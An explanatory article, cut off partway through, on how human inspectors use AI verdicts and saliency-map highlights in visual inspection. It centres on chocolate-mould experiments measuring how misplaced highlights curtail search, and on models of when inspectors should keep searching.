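# Why inspectors differ in how they use AI highlights and explanations

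## AI verdicts, highlights and the inspector's own analysis

Visual inspection is the examination of objects, or images of them, for faults. Factory workers check circuit boards for missing components, radiologists read chest X-rays for lesions, and airport staff screen luggage for weapons. In many of these jobs, an image classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort images into classes, now also gives a verdict of faulty or intact for each image. A person sees the verdict and makes the decision. Some systems add a highlight, a box or heatmap (a coloured overlay) on the area that supposedly led to the verdict. Highlights belong to explainable AI, methods for making the output of AI systems understandable to people. Some inspectors look at the marked spot and decide, while others search the whole image as they would without a highlight.

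In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on a real inspection task at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Workers had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, with a picture of a faultless board for comparison. The AI gave each image a quality score between 0 and 100. Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect, so the score served as a verdict. One group, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap over the suspected defect.

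An AI verdict without a highlight tells the inspector whether there is a fault but not where, so the inspector still has to do the whole search. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) call such a verdict an indirect cue and a highlight a direct cue. In some of the experiments they cite, reliable verdicts improved detection. In others they did not, because people kept searching for themselves, and people often overruled correct verdicts. A highlight makes the verdict much easier to check, because the inspector can look at one place and see whether there is a fault. The risk is that inspectors do this check instead of their own analysis, which means examining the material themselves, especially outside the highlight. Little is lost if the highlight is on the fault, but if it is somewhere else, only the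 inspector's own analysis will find the fault.

### How a saliency map arises and why it can mislead

Most highlights start as a saliency map, which gives each area of an image a value for its influence on the classifier's output. Gradient-based methods work backwards from the score for "faulty". The most common one, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network, where each of many pattern detectors produces a coarse grid of values showing where in the image it responded. Grad-CAM calculates how much a small change in each value would change the score, then averages the results across each detector's grid to get that detector's weight. It adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Perturbation-based methods don't need access to the inside of the network. They cover or alter one patch of the image at a time and record how much the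 score changes. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 studies from industry and medicine, rates gradient-based maps as fast but coarse, and perturbation-based maps as more detailed but slower and less robust.

The map comes from a second calculation on top of the classifier, with its own errors. Müller and colleagues point out that different methods can produce strikingly different maps for the same classifier. So a verdict can be right and based on the actual fault while the map marks an intact area. The map can also be faithful when the classifier has reached the right verdict for a bad reason. If most defective boards in the training images came from one batch, the classifier may respond to the batch label, and the map will highlight the label. The inspector cannot tell these cases apart, and they affect the inspection in the same way.

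### The five outcomes

Müller and colleagues distinguish five outcomes based on both the AI's verdict and its highlight. They then compared these outcomes in a simulated chocolate factory.

| Outcome | The board | Verdict | Highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Capacitor missing | Faulty | On the empty place |
| Correct rejection | Complete | Intact | None |
| Miss | Capacitor missing | Intact | None |
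| False alarm | Complete, with a speck of dust | Faulty | On the dust |
| Misplaced highlight | Capacitor missing | Faulty | On a sound chip at the upper right |

"Miss" and "false alarm" refer here only to the AI's errors. A person who overlooks a fault makes an omission error, and a person who reports a fault that does not exist makes a commission error.

When the AI misses a defect or raises a false alarm, the inspector errs by accepting its wrong verdict. When the AI correctly reports a defect but highlights the wrong place, an inspector who accepts the verdict makes no mistake, but one who checks the marked chip can find it sound, conclude that the AI has erred and pass the defective board. Müller and colleagues cite a 2004 mammography study in which Alberdi and colleagues found the same kind of error. Marks on healthy tissue, in images that did contain cancer, led readers to conclude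 that the patient was free of it. Researchers who study visual cues call the failure to find an unmarked target attentional tunneling, and it has been reported in luggage screening, endoscopic surgery and the monitoring of military terrain.

An inspector's highlight benefit is the fall in their error rate when a correct highlight is added to the AI verdict, and their highlight harm is the rise when a misplaced one is added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector misses 10 in 100 faults with the verdict alone, 4 with correct highlights and 25 with misplaced ones. The benefit is 6 percentage points and the harm is 15. If 5 per cent of the highlights on faulty boards are misplaced, highlights prevent about 5 errors per 100 faulty boards (0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 15). If 29 per cent are misplaced, the gain disappears. A colleague with the same benefit and no harm would still make fewer errors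 with highlights at that rate, but a study that reports only the average effect of highlights would not show the difference between these two people.

Across displays and tasks, cues that help more also tend to cause more errors when they fail. This is true of more reliable cues and of cues used in difficult tasks. Müller and colleagues describe a 1993 radiology experiment in which full circles around suspected tumours improved detection inside the circle and worsened it outside, compared with dashed circles or a pair of bars.

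### Reliance, trust and the reasons people differ

Reliance is the behaviour of letting the AI's output shape the decision, and it is often sensible. Over-reliance means following wrong AI output when one's own analysis could have shown it to be wrong. Missing a crack that the image does not show is therefore not over-reliance. The wrong output can be the verdict or, as with the mammograms, the highlight.

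Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by asking people about it, and it can move in the opposite direction to performance. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), participants checked whether software had correctly aligned two kinds of medical image. They were 71 per cent accurate with the AI's output alone and 68 per cent accurate when it came with explanations, yet they rated the version with explanations higher for trust and helpfulness. Participants in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) found boxes easier to understand than heatmaps (average ratings of 3.67 and 2.73). Those ratings are useful to a designer, but they don't measure how either display affects the search. A study that claims to show who relies on highlights therefore needs to record decisions or gaze,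 because a questionnaire about trust is not enough.

Two inspectors who both stop after checking the highlight may do so for unrelated reasons. One possible reason is a trait, a lasting characteristic that researchers can measure apart from the task. An example is need for cognition, how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking, which is measured with a questionnaire. Another possible reason is domain expertise, meaning skill and experience in the inspection task itself. Someone who has checked the same type of board for ten years may see the missing capacitor before noticing the heatmap. A third is AI expertise, meaning knowledge of how classifiers and saliency maps work.

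Inspectors also differ in strategy, the rule they follow in the task, such as "stop once the highlight checks out". A strategy can change within an hour, after an instruction or an unpleasant surprise. Traits and expertise may well act by shaping strategy. For example, someone who enjoys effortful thinking may adopt the rule of always searching the whole board. The distinction matters to employers because an instruction may be enough to change a strategy, while expertise takes months or years of practice, and employers have to select for a trait or work around it.

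### What reviews of saliency maps have found

Research on saliency maps has mostly tested whether they help people on average, and the results are mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies from 52 publications, based on a literature search in February 2024. All the studies used maps from real classifiers (57.4 per cent used Grad-CAM) and measured what people did with the maps rather than what they thought of them. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison condition without explanations, 55.3 per cent reported a benefit, 29.8 per cent reported harm and 70.2 per cent found no difference. The shares exceed 100 per cent because one study can report several results. Müller warns against reading too much into them, since a benefit in a single condition counts as much as a benefit throughout. Only 52.9 per cent of the 68 studies reported any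 statistical analysis of human performance.

The task made more difference than the method behind the map. In about half the studies, people had to judge the AI, for instance by predicting its output or noticing that it relied on an irrelevant feature. Maps often helped with this, mainly when the AI was wrong. Inspection is a task about the image itself. Maps helped less often with such tasks, and usually only when the AI's prediction was correct. In one medical study, maps improved diagnosis when the disease was present but also led physicians to diagnose it in healthy patients. The evidence for this pattern is fairly thin. Besides that study, Müller cites four publications in which novices learned to tell similar classes apart.

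Highlights may still be useful in inspection. In most of the review's image tasks, people had to identify something, such as the species of a bird, and knowing where to look is not enough for that. Searching for a fault is a different task, and older research on visual cues consistently found that correct marks help with it. Müller had to leave out the saliency-map studies of target detection because they did not separate the effect of the map from the effect of having an AI at all. The review also excluded studies with simulated highlights, including the chocolate-factory experiments.

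The Siemens experiment appeared after the review's search and fits this reading. Senoner and colleagues analysed 48 workers and measured balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of sound boards approved. It was 88.6 per cent with the score alone and 96.3 per cent with the heatmap. Workers with heatmaps also overruled more of the AI's wrong predictions (96.9 against 86.4 per cent). A parallel experiment with 113 radiologists and 50 chest X-rays showed a smaller gain in balanced accuracy, from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent. The radiologists found 90.4 per cent of the lesions in both groups, so the gain came entirely from images without lesions. Those with heatmaps overruled fewer wrong predictions (50.8 against 57.7 per cent), a possible sign of over-reliance. However, the accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays and five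 of the 200 boards, which is very little evidence of how people, let alone any one person, handle AI errors. The published results also do not separate misplaced highlights from correct ones.

Müller's review contains almost no evidence on differences between people. Müller found one study that examined domain expertise, and it compared ways of drawing the map. Radiologists with more expertise did better with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones, while the colouring mattered for those with less expertise. This finding concerns what experts need to see and leaves open whether they search less. Two studies examined AI expertise. In one, AI experts relied on maps more than less experienced participants did when looking for faults in a model. In the other, they gained no more from maps than laypeople did in a simple classification task. The section on human factors has no entry for traits.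 At least 61.8 per cent of the studies used laypeople, and 8.8 per cent used domain experts.

The many null effects are not evidence that people respond alike. Müller and colleagues note that when a group appears to ignore a cue, opposite reactions may have cancelled out. If half the participants gain from a map and the other half lose as much, the average effect is zero.

No later review appears to have updated the count. The journal version, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), still has 68 studies, and the 2025 review of inspection methods compares algorithms, not users. The closest to a successor is Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. Its scope is wider, covering other kinds of data and explanation as well as images. Adding explanations to AI output improved performance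 by 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). Without the studies at high risk of bias, the estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Haag could not test whether AI literacy or trust changes the effect, because most studies did not report the relevant measures or differed too little. The meta-analysis also excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, because practice in one condition can carry over to the next, although these are the experiments that can measure how much highlights help and harm each participant.

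## Experiments on highlights in a simulated chocolate factory

In the chocolate-factory experiments by Müller and colleagues, every participant worked both with and without highlights. Each of the two experiments had 30 participants, and nobody took part in both. The preprint appeared in 2023, and the peer-reviewed version followed in a human-factors journal in 2024.

The researchers simulated the AI and placed every highlight by hand because the design needed a fixed number of each kind of error, especially misplaced highlights. A real classifier and saliency method would have erred unpredictably. Few studies have this kind of control. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 13.2 per cent varied the accuracy of the AI and 10.3 per cent varied the quality of the saliency map.

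### The task and the mix of trials

Participants looked at photographs of a mould, a tray holding 81 chocolate bars in three rows. They pressed one key if the chocolate was faulty and another if it was okay. A faulty mould had exactly one defect, about 20 pixels across in a picture 1,180 pixels wide. Before each photograph, a message showed the AI's verdict for 1.5 seconds. Participants then had five seconds to decide.

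In one block of trials, participants saw only the AI's verdict. In the other, a red box 80 pixels square also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". The order of the blocks varied between participants. Moulds that half of the participants saw with boxes appeared without them for the other half, with the faults in the same places, so easier faults in one block cannot explain a difference between the two.

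| Outcome | Trials per block, first experiment | Trials per block, second experiment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 42 | 70 | 46.7% |
| Correct rejection | 21 | 35 | 23.3% |
| Miss | 9 | 15 | 10% |
| False alarm | 9 | 15 | 10% |
| Misplaced highlight | 9 | 15 | 10% |
| Total | 90 | 150 | 100% |

Because the blocks match, the verdict-only block also contains trials labelled "misplaced highlight", although no box appeared in them. To participants, these trials looked exactly like correct detections, because the message read "faulty" and there was a fault. They are the baseline for how often people find the fault when the verdict is right and no box misleads them.

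Müller and colleagues describe the AI as 70 per cent reliable, counting misplaced highlights as failures. Its verdict was right more often, in 80 per cent of trials, because "faulty" is still correct when the AI highlights the wrong bar in a faulty mould. Seventy per cent of the boxes marked a real fault, 15 per cent were on intact moulds, and 15 per cent were on a sound bar when the fault was elsewhere in the mould. So when a participant checked a box and found no fault, there was an even chance that the mould was faulty.

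Participants could not have known this at the start. The instructions gave no figures for the AI's accuracy and suggested no strategy. In the first experiment, all ten practice trials showed a correct verdict, and none had a highlight. Participants had to form any beliefs about empty boxes during the highlight block, without training.

### The first experiment and its problems

The first experiment used six types of fault: air bubbles, fractures, hairs, imprints, nuts and scratches. Participants could press a key during a trial to see a picture of the intact mould. They also did three blocks of 30 trials without AI, before, between and after the two AI blocks.

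Participants made errors in 14.3 per cent of all trials with the verdict alone and 8.7 per cent with highlights. Highlights also cut their average decision time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds. The verdict alone did not lower the error rate compared with having no AI, so the whole reduction in errors came from the highlights. Participants were faster and more accurate with highlights when the AI correctly detected a defect. Highlights also made them faster on false alarms without making them less accurate, presumably because they looked inside the highlighted box, saw sound chocolate and decided that the mould was fine.

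The same habit is dangerous when the highlight is misplaced. On those trials, eye tracking showed that participants spent time looking at the empty box and correspondingly less time looking at the rest of the mould. The two changes cancelled out, so highlights did not change the average decision time, and decision times alone would not have revealed the drop in search.

Müller and colleagues did not consider these results solid, for two reasons. First, the faults differed too much in difficulty. The lighting across the mould was uneven, and bubbles were much easier to see than fractures. People will find an obvious fault even if they barely search, and may miss a nearly invisible one even if they search carefully, so error rates were a poor measure of how much people searched. Second, the blocks without AI made people look for faults unaided, which may have encouraged them to rely on themselves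 in the AI blocks that followed. The blocks without AI also took up so much of the session that only nine trials remained for each kind of AI error.

For the second experiment, the researchers copied one bar into all the other positions to make the lighting uniform, and they used only fractures, the hardest fault. They dropped the option of viewing an intact mould and the blocks without AI, and raised the number of trials per block from 90 to 150. The error rates for misses and misplaced highlights were about twice as high as before. Because all these changes came at once, a difference between the two experiments cannot be attributed to any one of them.

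### Errors and gaze in the second experiment

The table gives the results for faulty moulds. "Fault looked at" is the share of trials in which the person looked at the small area around the fault at least once.

| Outcome | Errors, verdict alone | Errors, with highlights | Fault looked at, verdict alone | Fault looked at, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 32.7% | 1.9% | 73.5% | 93.9% |
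| Misplaced highlight | 29.3% | 54.1% | 74.9% | 53.6% |
| Miss | 43.1% | about 51% | 68.9% | 68.4% |

Correct highlights nearly eliminated errors, and misplaced ones almost doubled them. The average highlight benefit, as defined in the previous section, was 30.8 percentage points, and the average harm was 24.8. For misses, which have no box in either block, error rates did not differ significantly between blocks. Errors on intact moulds were rare in both blocks (2.5 per cent for correct rejections and 8.1 per cent for false alarms), and highlights did not significantly change them.

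The verdict-only columns provide a check on the design. Without boxes, correct detections and misplaced highlights are the same kind of trial, so their figures should differ only by chance. The error rates are close (32.7 and 29.3 per cent), as are the shares of faults that participants looked at (73.5 and 74.9 per cent).

Whether highlights helped overall depends on how the trials are weighted. When every trial counts the same, errors fell by about half, from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent. When each of the five outcomes counts the same, the error rates were nearly the same (23.2 per cent without highlights and 23.5 with them), because the harm from misplaced highlights, which were rarer, then counts as much as the benefit from correct ones. The first weighting describes this particular AI. Given the benefit and harm found here, highlights on moulds that the AI correctly calls faulty would reduce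 errors as long as fewer than about 55 per cent of those highlights were misplaced. This assumes that people would keep using the highlights in the same way, which they probably would not if more than half were wrong.

Most of the extra errors on misplaced-highlight trials probably came from faults that people never looked at. In the gaze data for these trials, participants spent an average of 2.6 seconds on the rest of the mould with the verdict alone and 1.6 seconds with highlights. They looked at the fault in 74.9 per cent of trials without highlights and 53.6 per cent with them, a drop of 21 points that is close to the 25-point rise in errors. A smaller part of the rise must have another cause, because people with misplaced highlights gave the wrong answer in 54.1 per cent of trials but failed to look at the fault in only 46.4 per cent. In at least 7.7 per cent of trials, they looked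 at the fault and still passed the mould.

False-alarm trials may show reduced effort most clearly. When a mould has a fault, a short search can mean that the person found it or that they gave up. An intact mould has nothing to find, so the search lasts until the person has seen enough. In these trials, highlights cut the time spent on the rest of the mould from 3.9 to 2.1 seconds. The shorter search did no harm here because the mould was intact.

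### How participants differed

These averages could come from everyone searching a little less or from a few people who stopped searching altogether. To find out which, Müller and colleagues looked at individual participants' behaviour on trials with misplaced highlights, in two steps.

They first asked what evidence each decision rested on. A correct "faulty" answer counted as justified if the participant had looked at the fault, and non-justified if not. A wrong "okay" answer counted as justified if the participant had looked at the rest of the mould after finding the box empty, and non-justified if not, so a justified decision can be wrong. Someone who accepts the verdict without looking for the fault will make non-justified "faulty" decisions, while someone who looks only into the box will make non-justified "okay" decisions.

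Non-justified decisions were rare in the first experiment. The second had more of both kinds of non-justified decision, but most participants still made justified decisions in the majority of their trials. So participants did not typically just glance at the box and press a key. However, the standard for "justified" is very low, because a single glance outside the box is enough to justify an "okay" decision.

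Müller and colleagues then measured how long each participant spent searching the rest of the mould, separately for trials they judged "okay" and trials they judged "faulty". In the first experiment, most people searched for a medium length of time, a few stopped very early and a few searched at length. In the second, search times again varied considerably, and only a few people hardly searched at all. Müller and colleagues had expected gradual variation this time, and it seemed even more gradual than before. Some inspectors stopped at the highlight and some searched as if it were not there, but most fell between these extremes. A study that sorted participants into two groups would therefore be dividing a continuous range in the middle.

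This finding should be treated with caution because it rests on how the plotted search times look, and each person contributes few trials (nine in the first experiment and 15 in the second), which the analysis then divides by answer. It is unclear how much of the spread is due to chance. An average can also obscure different strategies used by the same person. Someone who averages 1.5 seconds may search for about that long every time, or may stop at the box in half the trials and search for three seconds in the others. Both people would appear at the same point in the range, but an instruction such as "always check the whole mould" would mean something different to each of them.

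Distinct strategies may also appear more readily in other tasks. Müller and colleagues mention a related experiment they ran, in which a mould could have several faults and the AI highlighted only some of them. A small subset of participants stopped looking for more faults once one was highlighted. The researchers suggest that sharper differences might also emerge in the original task if people repeatedly searched outside the box and found nothing. They also cite earlier work in which people kept cross-checking even when faults were extremely rare.

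### Speed and errors

Müller and colleagues also compared participants' decision times with their error rates. Only the second experiment showed a link, with faster participants making more errors.

The change in the faults likely explains this. In the first experiment, fast participants could still do well on the bubbles and slow ones could still miss the fractures, so time spent had little to do with the result. When every fault is a fracture on uniformly lit chocolate, inspectors have to search for it, and those who stop early are more likely to miss it. The larger number of trials may also have helped by making each person's averages steadier. The second experiment is therefore the better model for studying how differences in search affect errors, because two inspectors can behave very differently and still get the same score when faults are easy to find.

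The link does not show that highlights made the fast participants fast, because some people work quickly whatever is on the screen. To tell whether someone always works quickly or has cut back because of the highlights, one has to compare that person's highlight block with their verdict-only block.

### Why this is not simple over-reliance

People who missed a fault because of a misplaced highlight made the same mistake as the mammogram readers in the previous section. They checked the highlighted area, found nothing there and decided that there was no fault. They didn't trust the AI too much, because its verdict was correct on these trials and accepting it blindly would have led to no errors.

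Müller and colleagues also checked whether highlights made people report more faults on false alarms, as they would if they trusted the boxes blindly, or overlook more faults on misses because the absence of a box reassured them. Neither error became significantly more frequent with highlights. The only hint of extra trust was that participants agreed faster with correct rejections in the highlight block, although these trials looked the same in both blocks. In *How does correct and incorrect explainable artificial intelligence affect visual search?*, a conference abstract about the chocolate task, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld describe participants as checking the AI's specific suggestion without thoroughly considering alternatives.

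Participants did not believe that the marked bar was faulty, but they still relied on the box, which influenced where they looked and how soon they stopped. They relied too little on the AI's verdict and too much on its highlight to show them where the evidence was. A single score for "reliance on AI" would mix up these two kinds of reliance, and could even count the error as healthy scepticism because the participant disagreed with the AI.

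Müller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the behaviour. Participants may not have realised that a correct verdict can come with a wrong highlight. The researchers draw a comparison with animal recognition. If an AI labels a picture "dog" but highlights the grass, people can still see the dog, so they conclude that something is wrong with the AI or the explanation, not that the picture shows something else. A fault in chocolate is harder to see, so an empty box looks like proof that the verdict is wrong. Alternatively, participants may have known or suspected that the fault was elsewhere but decided that looking for it was too much work. The two experiments cannot show which reason applied to which participants. An explanation of how saliency maps fail might help people in the first group, while changing the display or making the search easier would make more sense for those in the second.

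With the verdict alone, participants overlooked 29.3 per cent of faults on the trials that serve as the baseline for misplaced highlights, where the AI had correctly said "faulty", and 43.1 per cent where it had missed the fault and said "okay". A correct verdict thus helped them even without a location. With highlights, the error rates for misplaced highlights and misses no longer differed, so a box that contains no fault seems to cancel the help that a correct verdict gives. Müller and colleagues conclude that a poor highlight can be worse than none when the verdict is likely to be right.

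It is also unclear how much searching would have been right. Müller and colleagues argue that over-reliance cannot be judged without a standard for how much checking is worthwhile, and they doubt that a long search for one bad bar among several hundred makes sense. Participants who saw only the verdict searched for longer and were wrong in 24.3 per cent of all trials, more than the 20 per cent they would have got wrong by accepting every verdict without looking. An overlooked fault in an X-ray or a turbine blade is more serious, so the same short search would be harder to defend there.

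### How far the results carry

The participants, whose average age was about 25, came from the volunteer pool at TUD Dresden University of Technology and received course credit or 8 euros an hour. The experiments recorded no experience in inspecting chocolate moulds among them, and they faced no consequences if a bad bar got through. *Explainable artificial intelligence for fault diagnosis* is the German Research Foundation's (DFG) description of a project that uses a chocolate-production scenario and has Müller as co-investigator. The project includes a field study to see how far such results apply to experts in a real plant.

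Some evidence from industry suggests that people look less at the material when they have highlights. Haslgrübler (2025), in *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?*, used eye tracking in a study on textile fibre production. People with saliency maps trusted the model more and looked less at the input than people without them, yet their decisions seemed to match those of experts better. This supports the average effect in another setting, but does not show whether the people there differed from one another as much as the participants in Dresden did.

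Two thirds of the moulds were faulty, far more than in most factories, so an empty box was more likely to be on a faulty mould than it usually would be in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 moulds are faulty, and that the AI detects 18 of them but misplaces the highlight on three. If it also raises 49 false alarms, 49 of the 52 empty boxes are on intact moulds. An inspector who passes every mould with an empty box would be right about 94 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent in the experiments. The habit that caused many errors in the experiments would then cause few, though each would be a faulty product that the AI had correctly detected. Some jobs do have high fault rates, for instance when inspectors see only the images the AI was uncertain about.

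The material also meant that the experiments could not test whether highlights affect how people judge what they find. Any deviation in the chocolate was a fault, so people only had to find it, not decide whether it was serious. In luggage or X-ray images, a box around something ambiguous can persuade people that it is a target. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller tested this kind of judgement with images of faulty chocolate bars that participants could keep or discard. Heatmaps had no overall effect on these decisions, but they led people to discard more bars when the fault was large but inconspicuous, and fewer when it was small but conspicuous. Both biases appeared only when participants relied on the heatmap without inspecting the original image. How much a person examines the material may therefore matter for judging faults as well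 as for finding them.

Some features of the procedure affect comparisons between individuals. The five-second limit capped how long anyone could search, and the analysis left out trials in which time ran out (0.63 per cent in the first experiment and 4.04 per cent in the second). Very thorough people are the most likely to have lost trials this way, so individuals may differ more than the results show. The researchers also replaced four participants in the second experiment because two could not see the faults, one fell asleep and one had judged the AI instead of the chocolate. These exclusions were sensible, but they removed some unusual ways of working. Block order may also affect half of an individual's result, because a person who has just spent 150 trials with boxes may search differently without them.

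Neither experiment measured need for cognition, any other trait, or expertise in inspection or AI. Each took place in a single session, so they do not show whether someone who searched briefly would do so again a week later. A participant who stopped at the empty box may have disliked the effort, misunderstood the highlights, been tired or had an unlucky run of trials. The stimuli and data are publicly available, but a new analysis could only describe the differences between participants more precisely, and explaining them would require new measurements of the participants.

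## Ways of using a highlight and what each costs

Inspectors can combine a verdict, a highlight and their own analysis in many ways, but five simple rules cover the main ones. Each rule determines what an inspector does with every image, so we can calculate how many errors it would cause.

- Follow the verdict: give the AI's answer without examining the image.
- Judge the spot: look only at the highlighted area. Answer "faulty" if there is a fault in it, and "intact" if there is none or if the image has no highlight.
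- Search unmarked images: if there is a highlight, decide by what it contains. If there is none, search the whole image.
- Check, then search: look at the highlight, and search the image whenever no fault has turned up, either because the highlight is empty or because there is no highlight.
- Ignore the AI: search every image as if it came without a verdict or a highlight.

The table shows the results of applying these rules to the 150 trials of a highlight block in the second chocolate experiment. The calculation assumes that people doing a free search, in which they search the whole mould without the AI's help, find 60 per cent of faults and never report one that is not there. It also assumes that they can always tell whether the highlighted spot is faulty. Both assumptions are close to how participants performed. With the AI's verdict alone, they found 57 per cent of the faults that the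 AI had missed, and with correct highlights they made hardly any errors.

| Rule | Correct detection (70) | Misplaced highlight (15) | Miss (15) | Correct rejection (35) | False alarm (15) | Total errors | Searches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the verdict | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Judge the spot | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Search unmarked images | 0 | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 50 |
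| Check, then search | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 80 |
| Ignore the AI | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 150 |

"Follow the verdict" and "judge the spot" both produce 30 errors, but not on the same moulds. They differ only on the 30 moulds with an empty highlight, which "follow the verdict" always rejects and "judge the spot" always passes. Half of these moulds had a fault somewhere else, so each rule gets 15 of them wrong. Overall, someone who follows the verdict passes 15 faulty moulds and throws away 15 good ones, while someone who judges the spot passes 30 faulty moulds and throws away none. A study that reported only total errors would not show this difference, but one that reported errors on misplaced highlights and false alarms separately would.

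The tie also depends on the experiment having equal numbers of misplaced highlights and false alarms. If there were more false alarms, judging the spot would be the better rule.

Ignoring the AI gives the worst results because the person doesn't use correct highlights, which make faults easy to find, but this ranking depends on how well the person searches. Someone who finds more than 70 per cent of faults unaided would do better ignoring the AI than following its verdict, but only a perfect searcher could do as well by ignoring the AI as by checking the highlight and then searching.

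The last column shows the effort the better rules require. Searching the 50 unmarked images prevents nine more errors than judging the spot. Searching the 30 moulds with empty highlights prevents another nine, or 0.3 errors per search against 0.18 for the unmarked images. An inspector who has time for only one of the two should search after an empty highlight and accept the unmarked images as intact. The rule "Search unmarked images" does the reverse. It may still appeal to people because checking an empty highlight can make them feel that they have done their inspection.

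With highlights, real participants made about 19 errors per 150 trials, between the numbers expected from "search unmarked images" and "check, then search". They were wrong on about eight of the 15 misplaced highlights, close to the six errors expected from someone who checks and then searches. But a group in which a quarter of the people searched only unmarked images and the rest checked and then searched would also average about eight. The error rates alone cannot rule out such a split, but the gradual spread of search times in the gaze data makes it unlikely.

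### When to stop searching

"Check, then search" causes the fewest errors, but that does not mean everyone should use it. A search takes time and concentration, and it only helps if there is a fault and the inspector finds it. The average number of faults found per search is the chance that there is a fault multiplied by the chance of finding it. In the experiment, half of all empty highlights were on moulds with a fault elsewhere, so a search after an empty highlight found 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 faults on average. If only one in 50 moulds with an empty highlight had a fault, the average would be 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, and an inspector would need about 83 searches to find one fault.

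Searching is worthwhile if the yield multiplied by the value of catching a fault is greater than the effort. All three can differ from person to person. The table below uses invented numbers for four inspectors who have just found a highlight to be empty, and who each value catching a fault at 10 points.

| Inspector | Believed chance of a fault elsewhere | Chance of finding it | Expected gain from searching | Effort of searching | Sensible choice |
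|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2 | Search |
| B, who has a less practised eye | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2 | Stop |
| C, who is tired | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 4 | Stop |
| D, who takes empty highlights for false alarms | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 | Stop |

B, C and D behave the same way and would make the same errors, but for different reasons. Practice in finding faults would help B, a break or a smaller area to search would help C, and D needs to know how often the AI gives a right verdict with a wrong highlight. Telling B or C the true figure would change nothing, because they already believe it. D's decision is reasonable given what D believes, but that belief is wrong for this AI.

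People can also stop partway through a search. Each part of the mould they find intact makes a fault elsewhere less likely. After one unsuccessful search, A should lower the estimated chance of a fault from 50 to about 29 per cent. If a second search were just as likely to find an existing fault, its expected gain would be 1.7 points, which is less than the effort, so A should stop. Someone who finds searching slightly less tiring would continue for slightly longer. Small differences in skill, effort and belief can therefore produce the gradual variation that Müller and colleagues saw, even if everyone weighs the same things.

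D's belief may be common. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies with the help of an AI. Participants overruled the AI when they had a strong view of the answer themselves, saw that the explanation rested on poor evidence, or knew of a limitation that made the AI unreliable in that case. Rejecting a prediction because its evidence is poor is often good practice, but it leads to an error when the verdict is right and only the highlight is misplaced. An inspector who knows how saliency maps fail could discount the highlight and keep the verdict. Most of the participants had technical backgrounds, and neither task involved images, so the study shows that such reasoning occurs but not how common it is among inspectors.

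These beliefs can also be hard to correct from experience. *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* describes theories in which operators decide whether to use automation by comparing its capability with their own. They cannot observe either directly, so they estimate both from the performance they see. Inspectors who always stop at an empty highlight never see the rest of the image. Unless someone tells them about the faults they missed, they have no reason to change their estimate.

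### Evidence that people weigh effort against yield

The effort account predicts that people will search less after an empty highlight when faults elsewhere are rare. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) tested this in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*. Their 163 participants looked for a T among rotated Ls, on a background that resembled breast tissue in a mammogram. One third of the displays contained a T. In these displays, a red circle marked the T 75 per cent of the time for one group and 25 per cent of the time for another, and otherwise marked an L. For both groups, half of the displays without a T had a circle around an L. A control group saw no circles.

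This design implies that when a circle was empty, the chance of a T elsewhere was 20 per cent for the group with reliable circles and 43 per cent for the group with unreliable ones. (Moher and colleagues give 12.5 and 37.5 per cent, which are shares of all displays with a circle.) Participants received no figures, but their average estimates at the end were 23 and 37 per cent, so they had a fair idea of the difference.

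They also searched accordingly. When the circle marked an L and a T was elsewhere, participants with reliable circles found the T in 42 per cent of trials, compared with 62 per cent for those with unreliable circles and 63 per cent for the control group. When there was a circle but no T, the reliable-circle group gave up after 3.3 seconds instead of about 4.5. If a full search finds 63 per cent of targets, searching on after finding no T in the circle would have yielded 0.13 targets per trial with reliable circles and 0.27 with unreliable ones, so the group that stopped early had about half as much to gain from continuing. In an exploratory analysis, the difference appeared within the first 30 trials after practice. These are comparisons between groups, so they don't show whether the individuals who gave the lowest estimates also stopped earliest.

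Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied effort and reward. They argue that explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance because checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task. In their experiments, people recruited online chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. They measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

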